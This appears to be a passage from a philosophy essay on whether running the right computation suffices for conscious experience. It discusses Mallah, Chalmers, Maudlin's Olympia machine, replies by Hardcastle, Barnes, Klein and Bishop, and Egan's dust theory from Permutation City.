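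Under Mallah's remedy, the physical state that holds a digit must not reveal the earlier digits that produced it, except where the digit itself does. The scale fails because a pointer at 3 reveals that both weights are on it, while the label 0 shows only that A and B match. A cell in the two-cell machine passes if it has just a high or low voltage, because a high voltage in A doesn't reveal whether the earlier digits were 10 or 01. A high voltage in B does reveal that A used to hold 1, but the rule allows this because the digit in B reveals it too. Under a second rule, the physical state that holds one digit must not reveal the other digits of the same moment. The clock and dial break both rules because their readings reveal every digit.

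These rules also replace the demand for separate regions, which Mallah considers too closely tied to physics to belong in a definition of computing. Chalmers had worried that the demand doesn't suit computers with virtual memory, where a piece of data may move to wherever there is free space and so has no fixed region. Mallah's rules seem to be better on both counts, though Mallah finds them too strict in places and adds exceptions.

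Piccinini took a different approach in his mechanistic account of computation. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, discusses it in terms of rules, medium-independence and teleological functions. A teleological function is what something is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. Roughly, a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to process things according to a rule that would apply equally to other materials. Rocks and walls have no such function. Critics object that a loose reading of "medium-independent" counts too many systems as computing, while a strict one may exclude what neurons do.

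For a theory of experience, I would put more weight on Mallah's kind of condition. It concerns how a system's parts behave, and a rock with a clock fails it however anyone uses the rock. If a system's functions come from its history or its usefulness to something else, it is hard to see why they should determine whether the system feels pain.

### Why causal organisation would fix experience

None of this explains why a system with the right causal organisation should have any experience. In the 1996 paper, Chalmers calls the account of implementation the easy half of the story, and describes the claim that minds arise from causal organisation as plausible but not obvious. His best-known arguments for that claim are in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

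In the fading argument, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The causal organisation stays the same, and the person says just what they would have said with their original neurons. If the resulting silicon brain has no experience, either the experience disappeared when the surgeons replaced a single neuron, or it faded gradually while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible, so he concludes that the silicon brain has the same experience as the original.

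In the dancing argument, Chalmers supposes that a silicon copy of part of someone's brain would produce an experience of blue where the neurons produce red. Surgeons install the copy beside the neurons, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience jump between red and blue, but the organisation would be the same in both positions, so the person would never notice or mention it. Chalmers thinks this is too strange to accept.

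*Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* repeats an objection from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that the fading argument has an "audience problem". Anyone who doubts that a silicon brain is conscious has no reason to trust its reports about itself, or those of a brain that is half silicon. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the chips could exist. Neurons respond to where chemical signals land on their surface and how far they penetrate, and they have to make chemicals to send on. A chip that did all this might have to be more or less a neuron. That would limit which materials could have the organisation, but it wouldn't show that experience depends on anything other than the organisation.

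A bigger worry is that the argument may also imply that a brain without the counterfactuals Chalmers requires has experience. In reply to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) proposed replacing the neurons with parts that play a fixed series of outputs, correct for what actually happens and wrong for anything else. The person's reports would again stay the same, so by the same reasoning the experience would remain.

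Mallah answers with a case in which surgeons remove pieces of the brain without replacing them and feed the remaining part the signals that the missing pieces would have sent. The remaining part behaves as it would have in the whole brain, so it never notices a loss. But it eventually shrinks until it is too small to have any thoughts. So experience must be able to shrink or fade without the person noticing, and Chalmers was wrong to treat that as too implausible. This is close to the stage in Zuboff's story when cartridges feed the two hemispheres, where Mallah would say that each half has part of the original experience.

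Mallah accepts that computationalists lose one of their favourite arguments this way. Chalmers might try to keep it by pointing out that a person with silicon chips can still answer an unexpected question about what they see, whereas a person with playback parts can only play the recorded answers. It would be odder for someone who can think about their experience to be wrong about it than for a recording to be wrong. But this assumes that responding flexibly to questions is good evidence of experience, which Schwitzgebel's audience doesn't accept.

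### Whether a brain runs one definite program

Even if a rock doesn't run every program, a brain might implement several complicated computations at once. Chalmers expects this, but doesn't think it makes implementation a matter of opinion. Whether a computer is running two programs is a matter of fact, and if each program were enough for a mind, he would expect two minds. He therefore suggests assigning a mind to a physical system together with one of the automata it implements, rather than to the system alone.

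Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation even leave open that the laws of nature permit systems that implement different complex automata simultaneously. As a small example, suppose an electronic gate has low, medium and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count medium as 0 along with low, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count medium as 1 along with high, it computes OR. Both descriptions get every counterfactual right, and both use the same separate parts.

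Mallah's information rule excludes both descriptions if taken strictly. On the AND description, for example, you can tell from a low output that both inputs were 0, but you can't tell that from the digit 0 alone. Mallah also offers a looser version, which treats a continuous range of voltages as a single value and so allows both descriptions. Nobody has shown that anything similar happens on the scale of a whole mind, but the conditions don't seem to rule it out.

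*Is the mind a program?* (EuanMcLean, 2024) and other posts on LessWrong use this looseness to argue that consciousness can't be computation. Whether a system has an experience, and which one, is supposed to be a plain fact about the system, while which program it runs is supposed to depend partly on how someone describes it. A commenter on *Two flavors of computational functionalism* adds that this is a problem only for people who hold both that experience is a definite fact and that it depends on what a system computes. Someone who thinks consciousness is a fuzzy category can accept that both are fuzzy. Another commenter supports this option by describing how he turns off his alarm half asleep, without realising what it is. He doubts that there is always a clear answer about what he experiences.

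To support the second half of the argument, EuanMcLean imagines an alien trying to work out what a computer is simulating. The alien doesn't know how the machine encodes its data, and supposedly could not find out even with unlimited computing power. In a reply to the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that such an alien could try every possible encoding and spend a trillion years on each. He added that a fact can be definite even if nobody can discover it, like the prime factors of a trillion-digit number.

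Byrnes's second point seems right, but it doesn't settle what happens if several encodings fit equally well. EuanMcLean says this wouldn't matter if they all gave the same experience, but "we're stuck" if one gave a brain thinking about the Roman empire and another gave a brain eating a sandwich. The commenter simon replied that both experiences could exist, unaware of each other. Chalmers gives the same answer about the two programs. It keeps the facts definite, but it may add many minds.

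EuanMcLean has a separate argument specifically about brains. Engineers design computer chips so that charges at the level of whole transistors determine what the chip does next, and the paths of individual electrons don't matter. A brain may have no such level. How fast ATP, the cell's fuel, spreads through it depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and heat, and these might in turn affect how neurons behave. Suppose the temperature in a brain varies between 38 and 39 degrees. If a simulation works just as well with 38.5 throughout, or with a random number in that range, we can leave the details out of the program. If the simulation goes wrong unless we include the exact pattern of heat, then a program without that pattern is not what the brain was running.

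Byrnes replied that a program doesn't have to reproduce every thought to be the right one. He imagines slight accidental interference between his neurons for "banana" and his neurons for "Red Army", which makes him think of the Red Army once every five years or so. If surgery removed the interference, he would still be himself, even without that occasional thought. Seth Herd, who has worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, added that if consciousness depended on all these details, people would lose it whenever they went near a magnet or their electrolytes were out of balance.

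These replies make it likely that a brain has some fairly robust organisation above the level of molecules, but they don't show that experience depends only on that organisation. Several levels of description could also count as robust. We can use Chalmers's conditions to check whether each description is true of the brain, but not to work out which of the true ones contains enough detail to determine what the person experiences.

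EuanMcLean also rejects the counterfactual condition itself. In an exchange about whether a waterfall could play chess, David Manheim stressed that a single game proves very little, since a kilobyte of fixed instructions could produce its moves. A chess program has to cope with other games as well. EuanMcLean replied that this brings in what the waterfall would have done in games that nobody played, and doubted that this could be an intrinsic property of the actual waterfall. But a glass is fragile because of its present structure, even if nobody ever drops it. The machine's tendency to stay at 00 likewise comes from the way its cells are connected, even on a run that never reaches 00.

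## From 1989: Maudlin's machine and whether idle parts can matter

Putnam's rock goes through a program's states, but it would not have responded as the program requires if anything had been different. Maudlin designed a machine that would respond correctly to anything on its tape, although almost none of the machine moves on one particular tape. As Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018), Maudlin's argument therefore doesn't need the claim that any complicated object runs any program. Maudlin assumes that suitable conditions about counterfactuals rule out that claim. He argues against the narrower claim that some Turing machine could be conscious because of the program it runs.

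### Three claims that conflict

Maudlin argues that nobody can consistently hold all of the following:

- *Sufficiency.* For each kind of experience, such as a toothache, there is a program, a starting tape and a sequence of states such that any machine that runs the program on that tape through those states has the experience while it does so.
- *Necessity.* Nothing has an experience unless we can describe it as a Turing machine carrying out some nontrivial computation.
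- *The supervenience thesis.* Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity during some period have the same experiences during it, if they have any.

The sufficiency claim is computational functionalism applied to particular experiences. The necessity claim goes further, because someone could think that the right program guarantees a toothache but that other things can produce one too. Maudlin includes it because computation would not be essential to consciousness if a system that computes nothing interesting could be conscious.

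The supervenience thesis is plausible because experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, or wonder about Fermat's last theorem for five minutes. Stimulating certain brain areas produces pains and visual experiences at the time, and electrical recordings from the brain vary with what the person is doing mentally. Maudlin's argument uses only a modest consequence of the thesis, that we can't change what a system experiences by placing near it an object that has no effect on it.

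### How Maudlin builds the machine

To run a program on a tape, a machine has to go through the right states and make the right changes to the tape. It must also be true that the machine would have followed the program if the tape had been different. Each different entry might have led to a different state, and that state to others, so we might expect a machine that satisfies all these counterfactuals to be doing something very complicated. Maudlin sets out to find how little such a machine can do while still running the program. He requires every change of state to be a physical change, so a rock sitting on a table can't count as being in one state from 12:00 to 12:01 and in the next from 12:01 to 12:02.

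Maudlin starts with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the toothache program. (The names Klara and Olympia come from E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, in which a student falls in love with an automaton.) Klara could be made of any material, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and can then fill or drain the trough.

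Maudlin then considers one run of Klara that is supposed to produce a toothache. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them during this run, and gives Klara a map of the changes so that it still runs the same program. If Klara visits a trough more than once, he puts a trough at each place where Klara will need it and joins them with a pipe so that they fill and empty together. During this run, Klara now simply moves along the row from left to right.

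Next he replaces Klara with an armature, a mechanical arm that travels along the row once, carrying a hose. The arm hits a rod to open the drain wherever Klara would have drained a trough, and water from the hose runs in wherever she would have filled one. Elsewhere a barrier keeps the water out. The arm makes all of Klara's changes in the right order but, like the two-cell player, it would make them whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin says that if it computes anything, it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input.

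The remaining parts supply the missing counterfactuals. Maudlin puts a float in each trough and latches it at the height that matches what Klara would have found there on this run. When the arm arrives, it releases the latch. If the trough contains what it should, the float stays still. Otherwise the float rises or falls and pulls a chain.

The other end of the chain leads to a complete copy of Klara, with its reading head already in that trough. The copy is in the state Klara would have been in at that step, but a block of wood between its gears keeps it from moving. If the chain pulls out the block, the copy starts running and another chain stops the arm. Every trough the arm passed earlier contained what it should, so the tape is as Klara would have left it, and the copy carries on exactly as Klara would have. There are N + 2 copies in all, one for each step from 0 to N and one that takes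 over if the arm reaches the end.

Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. Olympia is in a given machine state if a copy of Klara is running and is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough where Klara would have been in that state. On the chosen tape, the arm carries out the whole computation. On any other tape that makes a difference to the program, the arm would work correctly up to the first wrong trough, and a copy of Klara would complete the computation. Olympia therefore behaves as the program requires on every tape, and Maudlin says that having a program is nothing more than having these dispositions.

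### The same movements with and without a toothache

The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache when it runs on the chosen tape. If we remove the copies of Klara, the necessity claim implies that the arm on its own has no toothache, because it isn't doing any nontrivial computing. But the arm moves in exactly the same way in both cases. The copies do nothing during the run, and the chains can be so slack that their links don't touch. The supervenience thesis therefore implies that the toothache occurs in both cases or in neither.

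Maudlin argues that the activity in the two cases doesn't differ simply because different things would have happened in other circumstances. In a pinball machine, a ball that always starts from the same place with the same velocity always follows the same path. Removing some pins it never goes near might change where a ball launched differently would end up, but the actual ball would roll and bounce as before, and a physicist would explain its path in the same way. Maudlin adds that if anything could count as a difference in activity, even a believer in immaterial souls could accept the supervenience thesis, by counting every difference in the soul as a difference in activity.

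The copies of Klara are enormous, so removing them might seem a big physical change even if they do nothing. Maudlin therefore gives two versions of the argument in which the change is tiny.

In the "argument by addition", Olympia runs on the chosen tape and has a toothache. Before it runs again, somebody hangs a thin strip of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara. If a chain pulled out one of the wooden blocks, the gears would now close on the metal and jam. Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals, so a computational functionalist must say it has no toothache on the second run. But no chain moves on either run, and the strips never touch the gears.

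In the "argument by subtraction", Olympia runs repeatedly while its chains rust. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap instead of pulling out the blocks. The toothache has to stop at that moment, even though nothing else happens.

Neither argument assumes that clockwork is the wrong sort of thing to feel pain. Maudlin cannot understand how pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but he finds it no easier to understand how nerve impulses do. He also thinks that giving up the supervenience thesis would not solve the problem, because a computational functionalist would still have to explain how a strip of metal that touches nothing can stop a toothache.

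### A small Olympia

We can turn the two-cell player into a machine like Olympia. We keep the counter and the recording of 10, 11, 01, and add a spare linkage, which is a second set of the parts that work out the new A and B in the original machine. We also add a detector that stays still if the cells match the recording. If they don't match, it stops the player and starts the linkage. One spare is enough because the two-cell machine has no states apart from those of its cells. Klara has internal states as well as a tape, so Olympia needs a copy of Klara ready in the right state at every step.

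Suppose that somebody changes B from 1 to 0 after the first step, so that the cells hold 10 instead of 11. The cells after the second step are then as follows:

| | If nobody interferes | If somebody changes 11 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-cell machine | 01 | 11 |
| Player | 01 | 01 |
| Player with a spare linkage | 01 | 11 |
| Player with a jammed spare | 01 | 10 |

The player with a jammed spare stays at 10 because the detector has stopped the player and the linkage can't move. If nobody interferes, all three players work the same way, with the counter setting the cells. But only the player with a working spare has the two-cell machine's counterfactuals. If consciousness depends on having the right program, then a more complicated player could have an experience with a working spare and none with a jammed one, even though neither spare ever moves.

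### What Maudlin concluded

Maudlin's argument leaves open that a silicon brain or a brain made of pipes might be conscious. The silicon brain could have the same pattern of electrical activity as an ordinary brain, and the pipes could have the same pattern of causes, with pulses of water in place of nerve impulses. His argument applies only if we require just that one part would have responded to another, without anything passing between them. In that sense, a slack chain carries information about the water in a trough because it would have pulled out the block if the trough had been different. A rusted chain also hangs still, but it carries no such information because it couldn't have pulled out the block.

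Maudlin concludes that running a particular program is not sufficient for any form of mentality. Running the right program may still be necessary, and counterfactuals may still matter, but the physical activity in the system must support them directly. In Olympia, the arm carries out the activity while other machinery makes the counterfactuals true. Maudlin compares Olympia to a film, with each blocked copy of Klara as a still frame and the arm as the projector's light.

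The argument is less convincing for mental properties other than experience. Intelligence and understanding are partly a matter of what someone could do, so they might well depend on parts that are not in use. Maudlin replies that intelligence shows itself in particular acts. If it depended on idle parts, Olympia running a problem-solving program would solve a problem intelligently with the metal strips out of the way and stupidly with them in place, while making the same movements. This is odd, but less odd than a toothache that disappears when the strips are put in place. A teacher can test whether a pupil understands multiplication by changing the numbers, but can't test for a headache this way. The requirement that a system would have responded correctly to other inputs therefore seems more reasonable for thinking than for pain.

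### Letting the arm have the toothache

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle keeps the supervenience thesis and accepts that the arm has the toothache on its own. She compares Olympia to a machine that multiplies the water levels in its tanks. If one of the two numbers always happens to be zero, the machine only ever knocks out stoppers, just like a simpler machine that always answers zero. The first machine counts as running a multiplication program only because it has idle parts that would deal with other numbers. If Maudlin's reasoning were right, she says, a computational theory of multiplication would be impossible too, and she doubts that anyone would accept this.

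Hardcastle explains that multiplying two particular numbers depends only on what happens at the time, whereas running a multiplication program also depends on what would have happened with other numbers. She treats consciousness in the same way. Having a particular experience is just producing the appropriate output for the input, but being a conscious system also requires being able to have other experiences in response to other inputs. The arm therefore has the experience without being a conscious system. Similarly, she thinks that if the wind blew the leaves in her backyard into a configuration that mimicked her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have the same experience.

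This avoids the contradiction by giving up the necessity claim. But it's hard to see why the toothache program matters, since the arm has the toothache without running it. The leaves don't even produce a series of states by affecting one another. If they can have an experience by matching a brain state, Hardcastle is close to the stored-data view, and one can find such matches everywhere using Putnam's method.

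The comparison with multiplication also leaves out what is strange about Olympia. It isn't puzzling that a machine counts as a multiplier partly because of idle parts, since no feeling could come and go with them. But a toothache seems to be complete while it hurts, so it is strange that it could depend on parts that are doing nothing at the time.

### Counting the idle parts

The obvious alternative is to reject the supervenience thesis. Christopher Maloney (1999), in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Implementation*, argues that the copies of Klara are parts of Olympia even when they do nothing, so they count when we ask which program Olympia runs. Maudlin agrees that the metal strips change the program but denies that they could change the experience. Maloney reaches a conclusion about the experience only by assuming that it depends on the program.

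Maloney has a better objection to Maudlin's design. The order of the troughs, the positions of the rods and the heights of the floats all encode one particular run. Maloney thinks this is much like the trick with the rock on the table, which Maudlin doesn't allow. Maloney imagines a rock whose states somebody has defined to match a recorded run, surrounded by a computer that would take over if the input were different. Anyone who accepts that Olympia runs the toothache program might have to accept that this rock does too.

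A stricter account of implementation might exclude both machines, but a rule about labels, such as Mallah's rule about rocks, doesn't seem to be enough. Under Mallah's rule, a physical state that holds a digit must not reveal more about earlier digits than the digit itself does. Olympia breaks this rule because the position of its arm shows exactly which step the run has reached, and so reveals every earlier state, even if Klara's state at that step would not. The player with a spare linkage satisfies the rule because its digits are in ordinary cells, and a high voltage in a cell reveals only that the cell holds a 1. Somebody could make Olympia satisfy it too, by having the arm set a dial to the state Klara would have been in and adding a detector for the dial.

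### Requiring causes that operate

Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), argues that Olympia isn't computing, because a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Klara fills a trough because of what it has read, whereas Olympia's arm fills one because no barrier keeps the water out. If Olympia isn't computing, the sufficiency claim doesn't imply that it has a toothache that the metal strips could stop.

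Whether the water in the troughs is a cause depends on what counts as a cause. If a full trough had been empty, its float would have fallen, the arm would have stopped, and a copy of Klara would have gone into a different state. Olympia's next state therefore depends on the water, and on many accounts of causation that is enough to make the water a cause. So Barnes needs "active" to mean more than keeping the arm from stopping, perhaps that a physical process leads from the water to the next change.

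Even then, adding this condition to the usual counterfactuals isn't enough. Klara's gears do respond to the water, but some of them never turn during the toothache run because they deal with states that Klara doesn't reach. If we hang a strip of metal among those gears, Klara no longer has the right counterfactuals, although every cause that operated before still operates. The argument by addition now applies to a machine that meets Barnes's condition.

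A computational functionalist might say that Klara with the metal strip still runs some other program that is enough for a toothache. But we could keep adding strips until every unused gear would jam if it turned. Either the toothache remains throughout, in which case it depends only on the causes that operate, or at some point adding a strip that touches nothing stops it.

Barnes and Maudlin both think that a system's active causes matter, but they disagree about whether a computational theory can require them. Barnes treats active causation as part of what computing is, while Maudlin thinks a machine table leaves it out.

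Klein's *Olympia and Other O-Machines* argues that Olympia does compute but is a different kind of machine from Klara. An O-machine, also invented by Turing, is a Turing machine with an "oracle" that supplies certain answers in a single step, without computing them. Klein counts machines that merely reproduce a preset series of changes as O-machines, even if they would behave like ordinary Turing machines in other circumstances. He classifies a machine by its basic operations, which are the most basic places where somebody could intervene.

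The two-cell machine shows why interventions might matter. If we change A, the next B changes through the same link that would have set it anyway. If we change A in the player with a spare linkage, one mechanism stops and another starts. On Klein's view, the claim that a Turing machine could be conscious would imply nothing about such a device. But the two devices have the same table, so anyone who uses this difference to defend computational functionalism must accept that the program is not enough and that how the machine is organised to run it also matters.

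### Masked dispositions

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, describes the difficulty as a mismatch between experience, which depends on activity, and computation, which depends on structure. He tries to remove it with a dispositional theory of implementation. On this theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the implementing material's intrinsic properties (those it has regardless of its surroundings), and no extra structure is necessary.

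A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped. A glass in thick packing wouldn't break if dropped, but it is still fragile, because the packing hasn't changed the glass. Philosophers say the packing masks the glass's fragility. A thing can therefore keep a disposition even when the corresponding counterfactual is false.

This helps with the standby cartridges that could sit next to the neurons in a whole brain. If neuron A failed to fire, a cartridge would make neuron B fire anyway. But B still tends to fire when it receives an impulse and to stay silent when it doesn't, so someone who defines a program by the dispositions of the parts can say that the brain still runs its old program. The same goes for a metal strip among Klara's unused gears, since the gears that turn during the run still respond to the water as before.

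It is less clear whether the strips in Olympia merely mask a disposition. Each copy of Klara still tends to run when nothing blocks it, just as the glass still tends to break when it has no packing. If that is enough, Olympia keeps its program when somebody adds the strips, and the argument by addition fails. But we usually take a mask to be outside the object. If a manufacturer ran steel wires through a glass to stop it shattering, we would say that the glass was not fragile. So whether the strips mask the disposition or remove it depends on whether we count them as parts of Olympia, like the wires, or as separate things, like the packing, and it would be strange if a toothache depended on how we classified them.

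The rusted chains are a clearer case, because the chains themselves have changed and lost the disposition to pull out the blocks. And if somebody removes the copies of Klara altogether, no disposition is left to mask. Appealing to masked dispositions can therefore answer, at most, the argument by addition.

Klein's emphasis on activity is more useful here. The copies of Klara don't change during the run, so their dispositions seem not to count as part of the computing, with or without the strips. The arm changes, but it is disposed only to move along the row, hit rods and pour water. Applied this way, the theory implies that Olympia has no toothache in any of Maudlin's cases. This result is consistent with the supervenience thesis, but it means that satisfying the machine table is not enough for consciousness.

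The responses that an active part doesn't make still pose a problem. When Klara reads a full trough, its tendency to respond differently to an empty one isn't at work. If experience depends only on what happens, that tendency might seem as irrelevant as Olympia's chains. In an ordinary machine, though, the same gear can produce both responses, so we couldn't remove the unused one without changing a part that moves. In Olympia, separate machines produce the two responses. But this difference shows only that, in an ordinary machine, the ability to give the unused response accompanies the activity. The experience might still depend on the activity alone.

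### Deleting the branches a robot never takes

Bishop argues that unused responses contribute nothing to experience, without relying on an unusual machine like Olympia. He begins with a wheel Turing described, which clicks through a third of a turn every second unless somebody applies a brake. The wheel's state table has branches because the next position depends on the brake. If we know the brake will stay off, we can ignore the branches, and the wheel repeats positions 1, 2, 3.

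Bishop then imagines a robot, R1, that has experiences because of its program. R1 looks at a red square the whole time and keeps reporting the colour. Bishop deletes the branches of the program that R1 doesn't take, one at a time, until the robot can only go through a single fixed series of states. He calls the final robot R2.

If counterfactuals matter, the robot's bright red experience must change at some point between R1 and R2. But each deletion removes only states that the robot wasn't going to enter. Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect what the robot experiences, so he concludes that R2 has the same experience as R1. Since a rock can go through a series of states that matches R2's, he also concludes that if the robot has experiences, so does every open physical system.

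Chrisley's talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006) presents this as one half of a dilemma for computational functionalists. The other half is Putnam and Searle's argument, which applies if computing doesn't require strong causal conditions.

Chalmers answers that the deletions gradually turn the robot into something like a wind-up toy and destroy its beliefs. His fading argument relied on the premise that someone who thinks normally is unlikely to be wrong about their own experience, so he says it doesn't apply to a robot that is losing its ability to think.

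Bishop had already tried to show that losing sensitivity to the input doesn't matter. Suppose R1's frame store, the memory that holds the picture from its camera, gets stuck on a red square. R1 now reports a red square whatever is in front of it. But the rest of its program reads the same numbers as it would if a red square were there, so its experience should be the same, like a human hallucination of red.

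Bishop is probably right about this robot, but it differs from R2 because the parts beyond the frame store still respond to what the store contains. If somebody changed the stored picture to a blue circle, R1 would report a blue circle, while R2 would still report a red square. Chalmers makes a similar point about people. A blind person can't respond to light, but their thoughts still respond to one another, unlike those of someone preprogrammed to go through a single series of brain states.

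In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah finds a weakness in the claim that the deletions destroy the robot's beliefs. If they affected only the parts that handle vision and not the parts that form beliefs, the robot would still believe that it saw red, so a loss of beliefs couldn't explain how the red disappeared. Mallah also points out that opponents of functionalism could use Chalmers's answer against his original argument, by saying that replacing neurons with silicon chips gradually destroys a person's beliefs while preserving their behaviour.

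Mallah thinks that parts that only play back their outputs contribute nothing, so his own answer is the shrinking brain that he also uses against the fading argument. In his example, a brain works out that 23 plus 45 is 68. If we remove the part that adds 3 and 5 but supply its signals, the rest still adds 2 and 4 and believes that it has done the whole sum.

The shrinking brain shows how experience could disappear gradually, but not why deleting an unused branch would remove any of it. Whether it would depends on what we delete. Suppose a program contains the instructions "If the square is red, report red. Otherwise, report not red." We could delete only the second instruction. The robot would still check the colour, and the result would still make it report red. If we did this throughout the program, the robot might break down if anything were different, but the same causes would operate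 as before. Bishop has a good case that this robot would have the same experience as R1. But the robot's parts still affect one another in ways that a rock's parts don't, so it doesn't follow that the rock has the experience.

We could instead replace both sentences with "Report red." The robot would then make the same report whatever it saw, as R2 does. But this removes R1's check of the colour as well as the unused branch. Bishop seems to mean this kind of deletion, because he replaces a step that depends on the input with one that doesn't. He also has to turn the program's loops into a single line of steps, so something must keep track of which step comes next. Doing the same to the two-cell machine gives us the player, with its counter and its recording.

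Bishop's argument is therefore a serious problem for someone who thinks experience depends on the full set of counterfactuals. But someone who thinks it depends on actual causation can accept that unused branches don't matter and still deny that R2 has R1's experience. On that view, the experience can shrink as the checks disappear, because each check we remove was affecting what the robot did.

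## From 1994: the dust theory, on which scattered states form a stream

Bishop's stripped-down robot, R2, is still a single machine that goes through its states one after another. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan removes the machine too in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). One of its characters decides that the states of a mind could be scattered through space and time, in any order and with nothing linking them, and still make up an ordinary stream of experience. This idea is known as the dust theory.

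### A man computed out of order

The novel opens in 2045, when people can have their brains scanned and run as computer models called Copies. Paul Durham makes Copies of himself to experiment on. The first four shut themselves down within minutes, so he secretly disables the fifth one's ability to do so. This Copy wakes in a simulated flat in Sydney, where the muesli tastes real. His simulated brain runs seventeen times slower than a real one, on processors in a city he can't identify.

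Durham then changes how the computer calculates the Copy's states. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, he first uses coarser time steps, then scrambles the order of the states, and finally spreads the model over thousands of groups of processors around the world. The Copy feels no difference. In one trial, the computer skips ten seconds ahead and then calculates the skipped states in reverse order. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan explains that he wanted to dramatise the idea that the arrangement of a Copy's states in time or space shouldn't affect his experience.

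The Copy goes further, reasoning that if he can't tell his states are out of order, perhaps nobody has to put them in order, or even calculate them. Egan had already used this idea in "Dust", a novelette he expanded into the novel. Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000) quotes the novelette's description of a universe with no space or time, "just a set of random events", in which an observer connects them. The novel compares this to an anagram, since one set of events contains many worlds just as one set of letters contains many words. In *Simulated Leibniz*, a 1998 review of the novel, Shalizi summarizes the theory as the claim that every internally consistent ordering of events into a space-time looks equally good from the inside, so all possible worlds exist at once.

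The Copy separates the moments of one life, rather than the neurons of one brain as Zuboff's attendants did. He thinks the moments' own contents determine their order, because each contains memories of the ones before.

### The steps of the argument

We can set out the reasoning as follows:

1. A mind can be a computation, and the material that carries it out makes no difference.
2. The experience stays the same if the computation's states are far apart in space or have gaps of time between them.
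3. It also stays the same if the states occur in the wrong order, because the contents of each state, including its memories, fix its place in the experience.
4. No state has to bring about any other. It is enough that they all exist.
5. The universe is large enough, or disordered enough, to contain a match for every state of any given mind.
6. So every possible mind, including a duplicate of yours, has a stream of experience made of scattered states.

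Searle would reject the first step, because he denies that running a program is enough for a mind. A computational functionalist can't reject it, and has little reason to object to distance or delay. *Are mental states nonlocal?* (2020) describes a computer whose bits sit on space stations across the galaxy and exchange signals. If an ordinary computer can have mental states, it seems that this one can too. The paper calls it puzzling that a single mental state could depend on bits so far apart, hidden among everything else in the universe. According to the paper, someone who keeps the computational view can resolve the puzzle only by accepting that many other subsets of the universe also support potential minds. But if causes matter, the signals distinguish the computer's bits from everything else. Changing a bit on one station changes bits on other stations once the signals arrive, while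 the bits in a random collection don't affect each other in this way.

The step from scattered states to unconnected states is much bigger than the earlier ones. Durham's processors are far apart, but they still send each other results. So even if the Copy is right about all his trials, they support only the claims about distance, delay and order, because none of them removed the causal connections between states.

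Someone might defend this step by imagining that lightning destroys a man in the middle of a thought and, by pure chance, an exact duplicate of him appears elsewhere at the same instant and finishes the thought. Many people would be tempted to say that the stream of experience continued, although nothing in the man caused anything in the duplicate. But only one join in this case is due to chance, and on either side of it is a working brain whose parts affect one another in the usual way. In the dust, every join is due to chance, so there may be no experience on either side for the joins to connect.

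A believer in the dust theory could respond by using longer slices. A piece that lasts a second contains a working brain, or something like one, so it is much more plausible that the piece has some experience. But the universe then has to produce whole working brains by accident, which makes the claim about matches harder to believe.

That claim depends heavily on how we read the dust. Suppose that a state takes only a thousand bits, which is less than fits in a text message, and that we decide in advance how to read bits off the world. A random set of a thousand bits will match a given state about once in 10³⁰¹ tries. The visible universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and if each had supplied a billion tries a second since the Big Bang, the total would be only about 10¹⁰⁷. An infinite universe with enough variety would still contain a match. If we instead chose which bits to count after looking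 at them, a single 0 and a single 1 would be enough for every mind, since we could point to them in whatever order we liked.

### Running the two-cell machine backwards

The scrambled trial is possible in miniature. The new B in the two-cell machine is the old A, so we can read off the old A directly. The new A is the old A XOR the old B, so the old B must be the new A XOR the new B. This lets us find the state before any given state:

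| Cells now | Old A | Old B | State before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 00 |

We can also skip ahead, because from 10 the machine repeats every three steps. It will be at 01 after two steps and at 11 after a million. To copy Durham's trial, we start at 10, jump to 01, and then work backwards to calculate 11. The states occur in the order 10, 01, 11, although the program's order is 10, 11, 01.

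The backward calculation is still a causal process. If somebody changes 01 to 00, the next state we calculate is 00 instead of 11. The backward rule is the original rule with the names of the cells exchanged, so a machine built to run backwards would have the same causal graph with A and B swapped. Later states of the program would cause earlier ones. If a subject had experiences during such a run, that would be a reason to think the direction of the causes doesn't matter, but it wouldn't follow that the causes themselves don't matter.

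Most programs can't run backwards like this. The machine with the catch can reach 11 from either 10 or 00, so someone who finds it at 11 can't tell which state came before. Ordinary software loses information about its earlier states in the same way whenever it overwrites a value. We could make it reversible by saving every overwritten value, but we would first have to run it forwards to get those values.

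Egan encountered a version of this problem. In the machine with the catch, 00 is what mathematicians call a Garden of Eden, a state that no state leads to. Durham starts a simulated world from a Garden of Eden, believing that anyone who later traced the world's history back to that state would have found its only possible history. The mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill undermines this belief. If a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all follow one local rule) has a Garden of Eden, it must have two different states that lead to the same next state. A history traced backwards may therefore fork, as it does at 11.

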